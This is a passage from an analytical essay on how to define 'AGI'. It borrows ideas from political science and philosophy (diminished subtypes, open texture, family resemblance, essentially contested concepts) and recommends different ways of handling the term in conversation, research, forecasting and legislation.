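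"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" recommends many specific goals instead of one, chosen by a wider group of people. It considers the best objection to its position, that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. It concedes that it can't rule this out, and credits "Levels of AGI" with separating several disagreements that people usually treat as one. But it argues that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. It also argues that the words "intelligence" and "general" raise expectations so high that careful definitions won't stop the hype.

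The argument about goals is convincing, because a team that wants to detect tumors or translate contracts can tell whether it is succeeding without defining AGI. The argument about hype is weaker, because narrower terms get hyped too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves complain about researchers who saw evidence of "imagination" in a model that linked objects to their visual context. They propose that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a good reason to do research, but it is even less definite than AGI as a test of success.

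### Dividing it with adjectives

Political scientists faced a similar choice when many countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the former communist world began to hold elections. Some of these countries lacked things people expect of a democracy, such as freedom of speech. In *Democracy with Adjectives*, Collier and Levitsky (1997) found that scholars had responded with hundreds of qualified labels, such as "illiberal democracy", "military-dominated democracy" and "protodemocracy".

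Some adjectives add a property. Every federal democracy is a democracy, so calling a half-democratic country a "federal democracy" stretches the word as much as calling it a democracy. Other adjectives indicate that a property is missing. An "illiberal democracy" has elections but not full civil liberties, so calling a country one is a smaller claim than calling it a democracy. Collier recommended such labels, known as diminished subtypes, for partial cases. In Collier and Levitsky's example, Britain and the United States count as democracies, Guatemala in the mid-1990s probably does not, and of the three only Guatemala counts as an "illiberal democracy".

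The same difference exists for AI. Someone who calls a system "open-weight AGI" claims that it is AGI and that anyone can download it. Someone who calls a system "text-only AGI" admits that it can't see, hear or move, and claims generality only for what people can do through text.

Whether an adjective adds to a noun's meaning or subtracts from it depends on how the noun is defined, which Collier and Levitsky call the root definition. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell wrote of "delegative democracies", where other branches of government hardly restrain the president. He counted these countries as full democracies because his definition did not require such restraints. Under a definition that did, they would be partial democracies. The same is true of "AGI without goals of its own". Chen and colleagues don't require goals, so for them the phrase describes a complete AGI, while Conner,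 who thinks goals are probably necessary, would take it to describe an incomplete one. A writer who uses the phrase should therefore also state the root definition.

Neither "emerging AGI" nor "proto-AGI" specifies which property a system lacks, though both sound modest. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI at least defines "Emerging", but Aguilera Briones points out that the next level, "Competent", is the one closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. A reader who sees only "emerging AGI" in a headline may therefore think that AGI in the older sense has begun to arrive. "Proto-AGI" has no standard definition. Both terms also hint that AGI will follow, without specifying when.

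A simple way to test a qualifier is to ask what would show that it is wrong. "Text-only" is wrong if the system can describe a photograph. "Proto-" can't be tested this way until the speaker says what the system lacks and what it should develop into, and until then it only makes the claim easier to defend.

When something lacks too many of the properties a noun implies, the noun itself is misleading. Scholars had called Colombia's government from 1958 to 1974 a "restricted", "controlled", "limited" or "oligarchical" democracy. The political scientist Bruce Bagley rejected these labels and classed it as a type of authoritarian regime. Similarly, "AGI without memory, goals or the ability to learn" is a confusing name for a chatbot.

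Collier and Levitsky describe another way to handle doubtful cases, which is to add a requirement to the root definition. In Chile, El Salvador and Paraguay, voters chose governments that had little power over the army. Some scholars then added to the definition of democracy that an elected government must be able to govern, which people studying older democracies had taken for granted. Long-term memory has a similar history in AI. It became worth listing only when systems appeared without it, so adding it makes an old assumption explicit. But Collier and Levitsky warn against "definitional gerrymandering", in which someone writes a new definition for every awkward case. Each change also unsettles the labels that depend on the old definition.

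### Separate names for separate dangers

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the subject by consequence. Besides AGI and Recursive AI, they define five types of AI that matter for strategy and may arrive before or after AGI:

| Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure |
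| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people |

Narrower terms are useful because a system could be dangerous in one way without meeting most definitions of AGI. A model that forgets every conversation might still be able to attack a power grid, and someone who asks only when AGI will arrive could miss that danger.

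Some of these names are easier to apply than others. "Virtually all domains of interest" is about as vague as "most economically valuable work". "Pandemic AI" is clearer, but nobody can safely test the full ability, so testers have to use harmless tasks and argue that success at them predicts it.

Adding names also gives readers more to remember, and writers may coin them to attract attention. Collier and Levitsky feared that their own field could turn into a contest to invent "the next famous concept". A new name is worth adding if it distinguishes between systems that people would treat differently.

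### Keeping a word with open edges

A complete definition may be too much to ask of any word. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even ordinary terms have "open texture". His example was a cat. We can usually recognize one, but if it later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, we wouldn't know whether to still call it a cat. According to Margalit's summary of the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation, because we can't foresee them all.

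A term has open texture if unforeseen cases could make it unclear whether the term applies. This differs from vagueness, because a vague term such as "tall" already has borderline cases, while "cat" has few, though strange events could create some. Language models created such cases for "general intelligence", which had seemed clear enough when it applied only to people. Even a perfect definition of AGI written today might not settle whether it applies to a system built next year that its author never imagined.

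*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not clearly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. If people disagree about whether a system is AGI because nobody has tested whether it remembers what happened last week, they need a test. If they know exactly what it remembers and still disagree, they need to decide how to use the term. Open texture justifies only uncertainty about how to use the term, and only in cases nobody foresaw. Familiar distinctions, such as the one between dogs and cats, remain clear.

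A useful word may also lack a property that all its cases share. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some concepts to a family whose members resemble one another although no single feature runs through all of them. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, show how Sartori's method can destroy such a concept. They imagine six cases and six properties, where each case lacks a different property:

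| Case | Missing property | Properties shared by all cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 3 | 1, 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 |
| F | 1 | None |

Any two of the six cases share four properties, but no property is common to all six. A researcher who starts with the properties of case A and removes any that a later case lacks will end up with none, and may abandon the concept despite this overlap.

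This kind of concept can still exclude things if someone sets how much resemblance is enough. With six properties that are each present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations. Requiring at least five properties admits seven combinations, while requiring only one admits 63. Admitting anything that nearly matches an earlier member is worse still, because each new member could lack one more property than the last, until a case with none of them gets in.

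A rule requiring any five of six properties could also accommodate Stephen Hawking, whose example Chen and colleagues used to drop the body as a requirement for everyone. Suppose the six properties are wide knowledge, reasoning, learning, long-term memory, independent goals and physical skill. Hawking would qualify with the first five, so physical skill could stay on the list. A language model that lacked both independent goals and physical skill would not qualify.

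Collier and Mahon add that researchers must explain why the properties belong together, which is harder for AI than for people because developers can build a system that has one property without the others. Anyone who defends AGI as a family-resemblance concept should therefore say what a system with five of the properties could do that a system with three could not.

### The cost of giving up a word

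Sartori, who asked for clear boundaries, also warned against reducing a concept to whatever someone can measure. An operational definition gives a procedure for checking whether a term applies and discards any meaning the procedure doesn't cover. He gave the example of replacing "social class" with figures for income, occupation and education. The figures are useful, but they leave out much of what people want the concept to explain. If researchers kept only the test of 500 computer tasks and dropped the broader idea of general intelligence, they would have no way to say that the test had missed something.

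Some people also argue that a word is worth defending when others weaken it, because if careful speakers give it up, only careless ones will still use it. Companies apply "AGI" loosely because it still suggests something impressive, and there is still a real difference between trying to build a system that can do almost anything and trying to build a better spam filter.

This view has some historical support. Goertzel and Pennachin adopted "AGI" partly because "AI" had come to cover narrow programs, but the meaning of "AGI" then weakened too. "Recursive self-improvement" lost its requirement of independence within months. A replacement for "AGI" would come under the same pressure as soon as it was worth money. But defending the existing term means stating its boundary and objecting when someone ignores it, which takes about as much work as defining a new term.

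### If the disagreement never ends

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argues that people can disagree endlessly about a word, such as "art" or "democracy", without being confused or dishonest. He imagines a game like skittles in which teams play continuously and nobody keeps score. The champions are whichever team plays best, but one team's supporters most admire speed, while others prefer accuracy or spin. Each group therefore calls its own team "the champions" and tries to win over the rest.

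Gallie sets five conditions for such a concept:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders.
4. New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

AGI fits these conditions well. Companies announce it as an achievement, it combines abilities such as learning and memory, and people disagree about which abilities matter most. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise argues that the lack of a single definition is "not a bug", because people's ideas of intelligence reflect conflicting political, social and ethical values.

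Gallie considered the objection that the teams might be playing different games. He replied that they are playing the same game if they all learned it from a shared model, such as a famous earlier team, and differ only in how much importance they give each part of its play. Aguilera Briones, who applies Gallie's account to AGI, leaves open whether AGI has such a model.

Separate names would end some of the disputes over "AGI", because people are using the term for different things. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to people at all, and Huang's March standard was a company worth $1 billion. Neither describes the same thing as a definition based on the human mind. But Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. both start from the human mind and differ over how much weight to give memory, so they are plausibly arguing about the same thing.

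Where AGI is contested in Gallie's sense, more evidence alone will not end the argument. Suppose a lab gives its next model an excellent long-term memory. People who thought memory was the only thing missing would call it AGI, but people who consider independent goals more important would not, and neither group would be mistaken. Evidence would still matter, because it shows whether the model meets each definition and may persuade people who have not taken a side. But a court or company that needs an answer this year has to choose a definition for its own purpose.

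### Choosing by use

Aguilera Briones notes that a definition good for one purpose can be bad for another. People who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness that would ruin a contract, and a forecaster benefits from a definition tied to a measured trend. So it makes sense to ask how much damage a misunderstanding would do, and whether the listener can ask what the speaker means.

**In conversation, the term "AGI" is fine until its meaning affects the answer.** A friend who says that AGI fascinates her doesn't need to define it. If she says that she won't train as a translator because AGI is coming, it helps to ask whether she means AI that translates well or AI that clients would hire instead of her, because the second is a much better reason to choose another career.

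**In research, it is better to replace the term with the result.** If a paper describes a new kind of memory as "a step toward AGI", a more informative sentence would be: "A week after reading 50 new facts once, the model recalled 40 of them, compared with five for the same model without the new memory." The paper can still discuss general intelligence in its introduction, as the larger question the experiment bears on.

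**In forecasting, it is better to divide the term.** A forecaster might give a 90 percent chance that by 2030 AI will match skilled workers at most computer tasks, a 40 percent chance that it will learn new jobs as quickly as people do, and a 5 percent chance that it will be self-sufficient. Depending on the definition, her forecast for "AGI by 2030" could be any of these numbers, and if AGI requires all three, it can't be above 5 percent. Publishing the three forecasts separately gives readers more information and lets them check each one.

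**A law should replace the term with the ability it is meant to regulate.** Suppose a legislature requires a license to release "an AGI" because it fears engineered pandemics. A company could argue that its model is exempt because it has no long-term memory, and might win, even if the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The law should cover any model that helps untrained people complete a stated set of harmless laboratory tasks much more often than they could without it. The threshold for coverage should be low, because missing a dangerous model could kill people, while a false alarm would delay a product. The translation company's bonus contract has no reason to favor either kind of mistake, because a wrong decision would only move money between two firms.
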